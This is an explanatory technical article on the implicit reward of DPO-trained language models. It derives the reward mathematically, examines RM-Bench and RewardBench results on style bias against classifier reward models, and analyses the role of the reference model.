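# Implicit Rewards from Direct Preference Optimization and Resistance to Style Bias

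## How a preference-trained language model can score answers

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these scores to train a language model to write higher-scoring answers. They also use the scores after training, to pick the best of several candidate answers. A reward model is usually a copy of a language model with the layer that predicts the next word replaced by a new one that outputs a single score.

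*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a way to train a language model on people's comparisons of answers without a separate reward model. It also showed that the trained model can itself serve as a reward model. The more the training raised the probability of an answer, the higher that answer's score. Using *RM-Bench*, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with wrong ones in varying styles, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) later found these scores more accurate than those of dedicated reward models trained on the same data, but other tests have found the opposite.

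### Preference pairs and the explicit reward model

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the standard procedure, a language model that already follows instructions writes both answers and a person marks the better one. People often find this easier than writing a good answer themselves, which makes large datasets easier to collect. One dataset in the DPO experiments has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in such a pair. In most of the popular datasets for DPO-like methods, a strong language model rates the answers of other models instead, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

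A label records only which answer won. Getting from wins to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies it. Every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by $p_i$ gives

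$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has about a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. The derivation of DPO relies on this fact.

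An explicit reward model, or classifier, is a language model that developers have refitted to produce $r$ directly. Inside the network every position in a text has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. The refitted model takes the hidden state at the last token of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) and multiplies it by a list of learned weights. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write this as $r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $h_{x,y}$ the hidden state and $u$ the weights. Training then minimizes, averaged over all pairs,

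$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected answer. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the label the annotator actually chose. If the chosen answer leads by 3 the loss is about 0.05; if it trails by 3 the loss is about 3.05. Practitioners usually go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

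### From a reward to a policy and back

In RLHF the explicit reward model is a stepping stone. The goal is a policy, the language model that writes the answers. Chasing the score without restraint would carry the policy off into text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores are unreliable. The objective therefore charges the policy for drifting away from a reference model, normally the model from which training started:

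$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and the reference model give identical probabilities, and it grows as they differ more. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

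This problem has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra reach it. Since both terms average over the policy's answers, they fit under one average, and pulling out $-\beta$ gives

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that it does not sum to one. Let $Z(x)$ be whatever it does sum to, and divide by it:

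$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. For a real language model, $Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute because it sums over every answer the model could write.

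DPO runs the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The uncomputable term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. The Bradley–Terry model compares two answers to one prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both scores and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can supply. Rafailov and colleagues put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$. The score that remains is the implicit reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$. With $\hat r$ as its symbol, the DPO loss is

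$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The DPO loss is the same function as the classifier's loss, with $\hat r$ in place of $r$. DPO therefore trains an implicit reward model even though it updates the policy directly, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this point among the things about DPO that are "often misunderstood".

In principle, restricting the reward to the form $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ does not limit the preferences it can express. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and that every family of equivalent rewards has exactly one member of this form, provided the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. The proof shows that a suitable policy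 exists, but training on a finite set of pairs may not find it. Because equivalent rewards imply the same preferences, comparing answers to the same prompt cannot determine the offset between prompts. With either kind of reward model, a score of 2 on one question and 1 on another therefore does not show which question got the better answer.

The loss also gives each pair a weight in every update, $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c))$, where $\hat r$ is the current implicit reward. The weight is close to 1 when the rejected answer's reward is much higher than the chosen answer's, and close to 0 when it is much lower. A simpler method that makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without this weight failed on summarization, where the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over.

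### Scoring an answer, token by token

A language model gives an answer its probability one token at a time, each token conditional on the prompt and everything before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, write the implicit reward accordingly:

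$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

In practice, scoring an answer takes two passes over the finished text, one by the policy and one by the reference model, and generates no new text. Each model processes the prompt and the answer and computes the log-probability of every token in the answer. The score is the policy's total log-probability minus the reference model's, multiplied by $\beta$. A classifier needs a single pass, so the implicit reward takes about twice as much computation.

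Ranking two answers doesn't require $\beta$, because multiplying both scores by a positive constant doesn't change their order. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the paper that introduced the RewardBench benchmark, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) compare the log-ratios without $\beta$ and count a win when the chosen answer has the higher one. When no reference model is available, Liu and colleagues set its probability to 1, so the score is just the policy's log-probability. This reference-free score did much worse in their tests.

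For example, the prompt "Which quantum idea does Schrödinger's cat illustrate?" could have two answers of three tokens each, the correct "Quantum superposition." and the incorrect "Quantum entanglement." The probabilities in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Token | Reference model | Policy | Log of policy ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| superposition | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.47 |
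| . | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| **Whole correct answer** | 0.100 | 0.211 | **+0.75** |
| Quantum | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| entanglement | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.29 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| **Whole wrong answer** | 0.240 | 0.238 | **−0.01** |

The correct answer scores 0.76 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives a 68% chance that a judge picks it if $\beta = 1$, and a 52% chance if $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original DPO code. The correct answer ranks first in both cases. The word "Quantum" adds the same amount to both scores, as does any shared opening, because the model works from left to right and the texts have not yet diverged.

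After training, the policy still gives the wrong answer a slightly higher probability (0.238) than the correct one (0.211). But the implicit reward is much higher for the correct answer, because training doubled that answer's probability and left the wrong answer's almost unchanged.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that if the reference model favors the rejected answer strongly enough, a policy can lower its DPO loss while still giving that answer the higher probability. They object to DPO on this ground. The loss depends on how much more the policy favors the chosen answer than the reference model does, so how well DPO works depends on how good the reference model was. This is a fair objection to using DPO to train a model to write answers, although by their own account the optimal RLHF policy would favor the rejected answer in the same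 cases. It is a much weaker objection to using the model to score answers, because the equation that ties differences in reward to differences in log-ratio follows from the form of $\pi^*$ alone and holds whichever answer $\pi^*$ favors.

Qi and colleagues used scores of this kind to select training data. They used a DPO-trained model and its checkpoint from before preference training to compute the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers for every pair in four datasets. They then trained other models on only the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. This worked better than training on the full set in over 67.5% of cases.

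A single term of the sum can reflect more than the quality of a single word. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO again with each token as a separate decision. The total is the same, and a term for the starting point cancels just as $Z(x)$ did. For an optimal policy, a token's contribution equals the reward for that token plus the change it makes in the reward expected from the rest of the answer. A word that commits the sentence to a false claim can therefore score lower because of errors that come later. The contributions also did not settle early in the training run that *Se-DPO* (2026) traces. The ranking of tokens by size of contribution moved steadily toward its final order, but the top fifth of tokens during training had only limited overlap with the final top fifth.

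### One number at the end, or a sum over every token

A classifier computes its score once, from the hidden state at the end of the answer, so all the network's information about the answer must reach the score through that state. The implicit reward instead adds up a term for every token, and each term depends on exactly which token appears there. Replacing a word with a synonym changes that word's term and can change every later one. Longer answers have more terms, which is how length affects the score. Because the implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, raising an answer's score means making the policy more likely to write it. This doesn't apply to a classifier, which no longer has the layer that predicts tokens.

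Razin and colleagues stress that the implicit reward from a DPO-trained model and an explicit reward model differ in little besides how they compute the score. Both can start from the same language model and minimize the same loss on the same preference pairs. When they rank answers differently, the cause must be the form of the score, the starting point or the training settings.

Before the first update, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every answer has an implicit reward of exactly zero, whereas a classifier starts with an untrained scoring layer. How far training must then shift the policy's odds to produce a given reward difference depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a Bradley–Terry reward difference of 1 between two answers requires a gap of 10 between their log-ratios, so training has to shift the odds between the answers by a factor of about 22,000. A classifier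 can get the same difference by scaling up a few weights in its last layer.

### Style bias

The loss does not measure correctness. If the chosen answers in the training pairs tend to be longer or better formatted, a score based on length and formatting will also lower the loss, with any kind of reward model. A reward model has style bias when it tends to score answers by length or formatting instead of correctness. Labelers can easily prefer longer or better formatted answers. In the 2023 DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 judge summaries and found that, with a simple prompt, it favored longer and more repetitive ones than people did.

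Liu and colleagues illustrate this fault with three sentences about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. They scored the sentences with a reward model named URM-LLaMa-3-8B. A correct sentence, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement" scored 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence, which added a remark on the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. Making the sentence false lowered its score by only 0.01, while adding the remark raised it by 0.19. One set of sentences and one model cannot show how common the fault is.

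## What the comparison on style and correctness found

To measure how common style bias is, a benchmark needs many prompts on which correctness and style vary independently, and earlier benchmarks mostly lacked them. Their builders usually took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. Strong models write in a recognizable style (GPT-4o's answers are long and well formatted by default), so a reward model could rank many of these pairs correctly by style alone. Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench to prevent this.

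### How RM-Bench separates correctness from style

In RM-Bench, GPT-4o writes both the correct and the wrong answer to most of the prompts. The prompts come from four domains, and each domain needs its own method for producing a wrong answer that resembles the correct one.

For chat, Liu and colleagues took 519 factual prompts from AlpacaEval, an existing benchmark, and had GPT-4o answer them. They then showed GPT-4o 23 examples of how to insert an error into a sentence and had it add errors to its answers in the same way. One example puts the city of Changchun in the wrong Chinese province. Human annotators kept a prompt only if the original answer was right and the new one contained an error, which left 183 prompts.

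For math and code, GPT-4o answered each problem several times with random sampling. An automatic check compared the math answers with known solutions and ran tests on the code. For each prompt, the benchmark keeps one answer that passed and one that failed, which gave 529 math prompts and 228 code prompts.

In the safety domain, "correct" means appropriate. For 157 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the correct answer helps, and the wrong answer is a refusal that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be over-cautious. For 284 harmful prompts, the correct answer is a refusal. An uncensored version of the open model Llama 3.1 8B wrote the wrong, harmful answers to these prompts, which are the exception to the single-model design.

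Each answer exists in three styles. GPT-4o's original is long and uses Markdown, the markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. GPT-4o made the second version by removing the Markdown and keeping the content, and the third by summarizing the plain text. In chat, the correct answers average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in long plain text and 40 in the short version. In code, the averages are 664, 628 and 503, presumably because the program takes up most of the text. Changing the style therefore alters a chat answer much more than a code answer.

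Three correct and three wrong versions make nine comparisons for each prompt:

| | Wrong answer, short | Wrong answer, long and plain | Wrong answer, long with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer, short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer, long and plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer, long with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model gets a comparison right if it scores the correct answer higher. Normal accuracy is the average over the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy is the average over the cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer is more elaborate, and Hard accuracy is the average over the cells above it.

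A reward model that always scored the longer answer higher would get nearly 100% on Easy, nearly 0% on Hard and about 50% on Normal. One that always scored the shorter answer higher would get nearly 0% on Easy and nearly 100% on Hard. Both would average about 50%, the same as guessing. A model unaffected by style would have the same accuracy in all three tiers.

The published averages give each domain equal weight, so a code prompt counts more than twice as much as a math prompt. Liu and colleagues give the number of chat prompts as 183 in their text but 129 in their table of statistics. The chat accuracies are all multiples of 1/549, which fits 183 prompts with three comparisons per tier. But 129 would bring the whole benchmark to 1,327 prompts, and *AdaJudge* (2026), a later paper on reward models that uses RM-Bench with the same nine comparisons, gives its size as 1.33 thousand. The released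 benchmark is therefore probably a little smaller than the one used for the 2024 scores.

RM-Bench varies only two features of style, length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues noticed that one classifier strongly favored answers that gave only code, without an explanation, but the benchmark has no tier for such answers. Nearly all of the benchmark's text comes from GPT-4o.

### Four matched pairs of models

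Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the models in the comparison for *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which tested whether DPO trains better policies than PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO needs a reward model, so for each preference dataset they trained a classifier to serve as one, as well as a DPO policy. Both started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had trained to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues ran four of these pairs of classifier and DPO policy through RM-Bench, with Tülu 2 13B as the reference model for the implicit rewards.

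The four datasets get their labels in different ways. In HH-RLHF, people compared a model's answers, and in StackExchange, votes on a question-and-answer site determine the preferred answer. Language models wrote and ranked the answers in Nectar. In Chatbot Arena 2023, volunteers chose between answers from two models.

Ivison and colleagues cut three of the four datasets to 60,908 pairs each. The fourth, Chatbot Arena, had only 20,465 pairs after they removed ties and conversations of more than one turn, although Liu and colleagues write that all four had been cut to 60,000. Each DPO model and its classifier still saw the same pairs, so this doesn't affect comparisons within a dataset. But differences between Chatbot Arena and the other datasets could come from the amount of data as well as the kind.

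The DPO models and the classifiers were trained with different settings. The DPO models were trained for three passes through the data, with $\beta = 0.01$ and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The classifiers were trained for one pass, with a learning rate that started at $10^{-5}$, twenty times higher. Ivison and colleagues updated the classifiers on batches of 512 pairs, while Allen AI's *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 DPO 13B* gives a batch size of 32 for the DPO model trained on HH-RLHF. By these figures, that DPO model received about 5,700 updates and the classifier trained on the same data about 120. The Chatbot Arena classifier would have received only about 40. The higher learning rate partly makes up for the smaller number of updates, and one pass is common practice for classifiers. But Ivison and colleagues tried several settings for DPO and took the classifiers' settings from earlier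 work, so some of the classifiers may have been undertrained.

In the main result, which averages accuracy over all nine comparisons, DPO beat the classifiers on every dataset, with 62.1% against 60.1% on HH-RLHF, 59.9% against 56.9% on StackExchange, 58.8% against 54.1% on Nectar and 57.5% against 52.2% on Chatbot Arena. However, the DPO models' reference-free scores were worse than the classifiers' on all four datasets. The percentages are from the preprint, which has only one version, dated October 2024. The abstract in the ICLR 2025 proceedings repeats the preprint's headline numbers.

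An average over the nine comparisons cannot show whether a model resists style bias, because what a style preference adds in one tier it mostly takes away in another. The appendix has the accuracies by tier:

| Training data | Reward | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | DPO | 53.6 | 63.0 | 69.6 |
| | Classifier | 69.2 | 61.4 | 49.7 |
| StackExchange | DPO | 79.5 | 63.0 | 37.2 |
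| | Classifier | 86.7 | 60.3 | 23.7 |
| Nectar | DPO | 86.7 | 64.3 | 25.4 |
| | Classifier | 61.5 | 55.5 | 45.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | DPO | 82.8 | 60.2 | 29.5 |
| | Classifier | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 |

DPO has higher Normal accuracy than the classifier on all four datasets, by 1.6 to 8.8 points. On Hard, it leads by 20 points on HH-RLHF, 13.5 on StackExchange and 14 on Chatbot Arena, but trails by 20 on Nectar. Three of the four DPO models are well below 50% on Hard, which means they usually scored the wrong answer higher when it was the more elaborate one. The implicit reward has a clear style bias on those three datasets, and on Nectar its bias is much worse than the classifier's.

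Some of these differences could be due to chance. If the three comparisons on each prompt are cautiously counted as one independent observation, the accuracies have a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, and the difference between two models has one of about 2. The DPO leads in Normal accuracy on HH-RLHF (1.6 points) and StackExchange (2.7) are then within the range of chance, while those on Nectar (8.8) and Chatbot Arena (6.0) are outside it, and the 20-point differences on Hard are far outside it. These standard errors cover only the choice of test prompts. Each dataset has one trained model of each kind, and a second training run with a different random seed might change the accuracies by an unknown amount.

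### High Hard accuracy as a preference for short answers

These numbers, even if accurate, don't establish that any of the DPO models resists style bias. The correct answer is the plainer one in every Hard comparison, so a model that tends to score plain answers higher will have higher Hard accuracy even if it is no better at noticing errors. The same tendency will lower its Easy accuracy.

The DPO model trained on HH-RLHF has the highest Hard accuracy of the 36 models in the full results, at 69.6%, and the second-lowest Easy accuracy, at 53.6%. It was 16 points more accurate when style counted against the correct answer than when style favored it. This is also a style bias, though in the unusual direction, and a policy trained to raise this model's score would presumably drift toward terse answers instead of padded ones.

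Upstage's DPO-trained SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct has the second-highest Hard accuracy and shows the same pattern, with 57.5% on Easy, 67.6% on Normal and 69.4% on Hard. The older DPO model tulu-2-dpo-13b has 86.9%, 66.7% and 37.7%. The two models are almost equally accurate on Normal comparisons, where style cannot help or hurt, but about 32 points apart on Hard. The main difference between them is which style gets the higher score, so Hard accuracy alone is not good evidence that SOLAR is much better at putting correctness before style.

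The spread among the matched DPO models also supports the skeptic's view. They share a starting model and a training method, but their Hard accuracy ranges from 25.4% when trained on Nectar to 69.6% when trained on HH-RLHF. If DPO itself made models resistant to style bias, that resistance should appear regardless of the training data. The direction of the style preference seems to come mainly from the preference pairs.

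I think this reading is right about Hard accuracy but leaves something unexplained.

A preference for short answers cannot explain the results in the Normal tier, where both answers have the same style and DPO still did better on all four datasets. Correctness and style have to be separated to see how much each contributes to a model's results.

### Splitting accuracy into a correctness signal and a style pull

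The calculation below uses the accuracies that Liu and colleagues published and assumes a simple model of how a reward model ranks two answers. It does not appear in their work.

Suppose the correct answer's lead over the wrong one is the sum of three things. Being correct adds a fixed amount $c$, the correctness signal. Having the more elaborate style adds a fixed amount $s$, the style pull, which is negative if the reward model favors plain answers. The rest is random noise with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The correct answer wins when the total is above zero. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the three accuracies are

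$$\text{Easy} = \Phi(c+s), \qquad \text{Normal} = \Phi(c), \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi(c-s).$$

Let $z$ be the value at which $\Phi(z)$ equals a given accuracy. An accuracy of 50% has $z = 0$, one of 69% has $z$ of about 0.5, and one of 84% has $z$ of about 1. Applying this to Easy and Hard accuracy gives two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives

$$c = \frac{z_{\text{Easy}} + z_{\text{Hard}}}{2}, \qquad s = \frac{z_{\text{Easy}} - z_{\text{Hard}}}{2}.$$

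The DPO model trained on HH-RLHF has an Easy accuracy of 53.6%, which corresponds to $z = 0.09$, and a Hard accuracy of 69.6%, which corresponds to $z = 0.51$. Its correctness signal is $(0.09 + 0.51)/2 = 0.30$, and its style pull is $(0.09 - 0.51)/2 = -0.21$. The style pull is negative because the model favors plain answers.

Normal accuracy plays no part in this, so it can serve as a check. A correctness signal of 0.30 predicts a Normal accuracy of 61.9%, and the measured value is 63.0%. The same steps for all eight models give:

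| Training data | Reward | Correctness signal | Style pull | Normal, predicted | Normal, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | DPO | 0.30 | −0.21 | 61.9 | 63.0 |
| | Classifier | 0.25 | 0.25 | 59.8 | 61.4 |
| StackExchange | DPO | 0.25 | 0.58 | 59.8 | 63.0 |
| | Classifier | 0.20 | 0.91 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | DPO | 0.23 | 0.89 | 58.9 | 64.3 |
| | Classifier | 0.09 | 0.20 | 53.5 | 55.5 |
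| Chatbot Arena | DPO | 0.20 | 0.74 | 58.1 | 60.2 |
| | Classifier | 0.06 | 1.07 | 52.2 | 54.2 |

The predictions are all too low, by between 1 and 5 points, probably because the style pull varies from prompt to prompt. This variation would add noise to the Easy and Hard comparisons, but not to the Normal ones, and so make the correctness signal look weaker in the Easy and Hard comparisons than it is. The largest error is on the Nectar DPO model, which also has a strong style pull. The simple model is therefore accurate enough to compare the two kinds of reward, but its second decimal is not reliable.

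The DPO model has the stronger correctness signal on every dataset. Its lead is about 0.05 on HH-RLHF and StackExchange, which could be sampling error, and about 0.15 on Nectar and Chatbot Arena. Estimating the signal from Normal accuracy alone gives the same order on all four. The skeptical reading therefore does not explain the whole result, because the implicit reward was at least as good at telling correct answers from wrong ones on these datasets, and clearly better on two of them.

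The evidence on style is weaker. Counting the sign, the style pull is lower for DPO than for the classifiers on three of the four datasets. On one of these, HH-RLHF, the two models are about equally far from zero in opposite directions (−0.21 for DPO and 0.25 for the classifier), so it's hard to call either one more resistant. On the other two, StackExchange and Chatbot Arena, the pull toward elaborate answers was weaker for DPO (0.58 against 0.91, and 0.74 against 1.07). Even there, DPO's style pull was more than twice its correctness signal, and Hard accuracy falls below 50% whenever the style pull is the larger of the two. Averaged over the four datasets without regard to direction, the style pull is 0.60 for DPO and 0.61 for the classifiers.

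That near-tie depends heavily on Nectar, where the classifier's pull of 0.20 is misleadingly small. Pooling the four domains hides most of the classifier's style bias, because its pull is 0.83 in chat but −0.41 in math, and these partly cancel. Without Nectar, the averages are 0.51 for DPO and 0.75 for the classifiers. Three datasets are too few to settle which pair of averages is closer to the truth.

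The correctness signal and the style pull are both measured relative to the noise in the model, so a classifier whose scores are mostly noise will be weak on both, as the Nectar classifier is. An undertrained classifier would show this pattern. But undertraining would not so easily explain the Chatbot Arena classifier, which learned mostly style in about 40 updates, possibly the fewest of all, and has the strongest style pull in the table.

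### Whether a higher score gives a better policy

A benchmark for reward models is useful for RLHF only if the models that do well on it also train better policies. Liu and colleagues tested this with the four classifiers from the matched pairs and the policies that Ivison and colleagues had trained with them using PPO. Across math, code and safety tasks, the correlation between a classifier's RM-Bench accuracy and its policy's performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With only four classifiers, the 0.55 correlation is at best suggestive evidence that RM-Bench accuracy predicts policy performance.

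A fifth classifier from the same series, trained on the synthetic dataset UltraFeedback, averaged 47.8% on RM-Bench, the lowest of the 36 models and slightly worse than guessing. Yet of the five datasets on which Ivison and colleagues compared the two training methods, UltraFeedback gave the best PPO policy, with an average of 62.2 on their set of 11 benchmarks. The PPO policies from the other four datasets scored between 55.9 and 58.7. The correlation was based on the other four classifiers, and including this one would presumably have weakened it.

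The PPO policies, which learned from the classifiers, also did slightly better on average than the DPO policies on all five datasets, with a mean lead of 0.7 points. On the four matched datasets, the classifiers scored below the implicit rewards on RM-Bench, yet the policies trained with them were a little better than the DPO models. These results don't contradict each other, because PPO has the advantage of training on fresh answers that the policy writes during training, whereas DPO only sees the fixed pairs in the dataset. A direct test would run PPO twice on each dataset, once with the classifier's score and once with the implicit reward, but neither group of researchers did this.

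## The reference model as the explanation

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that the implicit reward outperforms the classifiers because it uses a reference model, which a classifier does not have. Their short argument is that the reference model's probability "scales" the policy's in the formula for the implicit reward, and that accuracy dropped on all four datasets when they left the reference model out. They write that the data support the hypothesis.

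They do not explain why scaling should help a reward model tell correct answers from wrong ones, but there is a good case that it could.

### What the division removes

DPO starts the policy as a copy of the reference model, so the policy inherits the reference model's view of which answers are likely. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and moving one term across gives

$$\log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

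The reference-free score on the left side is the sum of how likely the answer was before preference training and how much the training changed that. The first term has little to do with quality. Each extra token lowers it, because every token has a probability below 1. Rare words and unfamiliar names lower it a lot, while stock phrases barely lower it. It can also be higher for a common mistake than for the truth, as in the earlier invented example about Schrödinger's cat, where the correct answer came first only after dividing by the reference model's probabilities.

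A further argument follows from the definition, though Liu and colleagues do not make it. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a token can add at most $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the log-ratio. This limit is about 0.05 for a token that had a probability of 0.95 under the reference model, and 1.39 for one that had 0.25. Much of what makes an answer look polished is predictable once it has begun, such as the second half of "Here are some steps" or the asterisks that close a bold phrase. These tokens can add almost nothing, while a content word that the reference model was unsure about can add a lot. A classifier has no such limit and can learn to add any amount for a heading.

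The ceiling limits only gains, so a predictable token can still lose any amount of reward if the policy assigns it a low enough probability. A long answer also has more tokens on which to gain reward. The ceiling therefore weakens the reward for polish but doesn't rule it out.

### A short correct answer against a long wrong one

Suppose a correct answer has 20 tokens and a wrong one has 200, with these hypothetical log-probabilities:

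| | Correct, 20 tokens | Wrong, 200 tokens | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | −20 | −200 | Correct, by 180 |
| Reference model | −22 | −203 | Correct, by 181 |
| Policy minus reference | +2 | +3 | Wrong, by 1 |

The policy alone scores the correct answer 180 points higher, but only because that answer is short. It would score the short answer just as far ahead if that answer were wrong. The reference model favors the short answer by almost as much, so subtracting its score cancels nearly all of the margin. The remainder is the change from training, which raised the long answer's score slightly more than the short one's.

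The subtraction therefore removes the penalty for length, as the hypothesis requires, but it does not make the score track correctness. In this example, training on the preference data raised the long answer's total log-probability slightly more than the short answer's, and the implicit reward reflects that. The short answer gained 0.1 per token and the long one only 0.015, but the long one has ten times as many tokens. Other numbers would give the opposite result, so the example cannot show how often this error occurs with real implicit rewards.

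### Accuracy without the reference model

On RM-Bench, removing the reference model cost the four DPO models between 6 and 14 points of average accuracy, and turned a lead over the classifiers into a deficit:

| Training data | DPO without reference | Change from removing it | Lead over classifier, with reference | Lead over classifier, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4 | −7.7 | +2.0 | −5.7 |
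| StackExchange | 53.6 | −6.3 | +3.0 | −3.3 |
| Nectar | 44.6 | −14.2 | +4.7 | −9.5 |
| Chatbot Arena | 47.8 | −9.7 | +5.3 | −4.4 |

Liu and colleagues published only these averages for the reference-free scores, not the results for Easy, Normal and Hard. Those results would matter because the score is now the plain sum of the policy's log-probabilities. Long plain answers in chat average about 300 tokens more than short ones. If each token lowers the score by about one point, as in the example above, a one-word factual error can hardly offset that difference. The score would then work much like a rule that always picks the shorter answer, with excellent Hard accuracy in chat and no ability to detect errors.

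Length alone cannot explain the Nectar policy's 44.6%, though. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would average about 50%. It would do slightly better than chance on the Normal comparisons, because the wrong chat answers tend to be longer than the correct ones in the same style (406 tokens against 351 in plain text, 489 against 423 with Markdown). The policy must have assigned many wrong answers a higher probability than the correct ones for some other reason, and a reference model should cancel that kind of inherited preference.

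Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench*, the conference version of their benchmark paper, tested many more models. They scored 14 DPO-trained models with and without the reference model on four kinds of pairs. Chat has fairly easy pairs, mostly with answers from a strong and a weak model. Chat Hard has trick questions and answers to subtly different instructions. Safety tests when to refuse, and Reasoning sets correct code and math against versions with errors. Averaging their figures over the 14 models gives:

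| Kind of pair | Mean change without reference | Range | Models that lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −0.3 | −16.2 to +35.8 | 11 of 14 |
| Chat Hard | −20.8 | −30.7 to −9.7 | 14 of 14 |
| Safety | −28.3 | −48.7 to −9.8 | 14 of 14 |
| Reasoning | +3.2 | −1.6 to +13.7 | 2 of 14 |
| Average of the four | −11.6 | −18.0 to −4.5 | 14 of 14 |

Removing the reference model also made the models harder to tell apart. Their averages ranged from 69.7% to 82.2% with it and from 59.6% to 66.8% without it. One would expect this if the reference-free score mostly reflected what all language models assign high probability to, and the log-ratio reflected what each model had learned from its preference data.

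Zephyr-7b-alpha and Zephyr-7b-beta, two of the 14 models, differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data. In the main results, which use the reference model, alpha scored 74.3% on Safety and beta 61.0%. Removing the reference model lowered alpha's score by 31.0 points and beta's by 18.3, so most of the 13-point gap from the data filtering seems to disappear without it.

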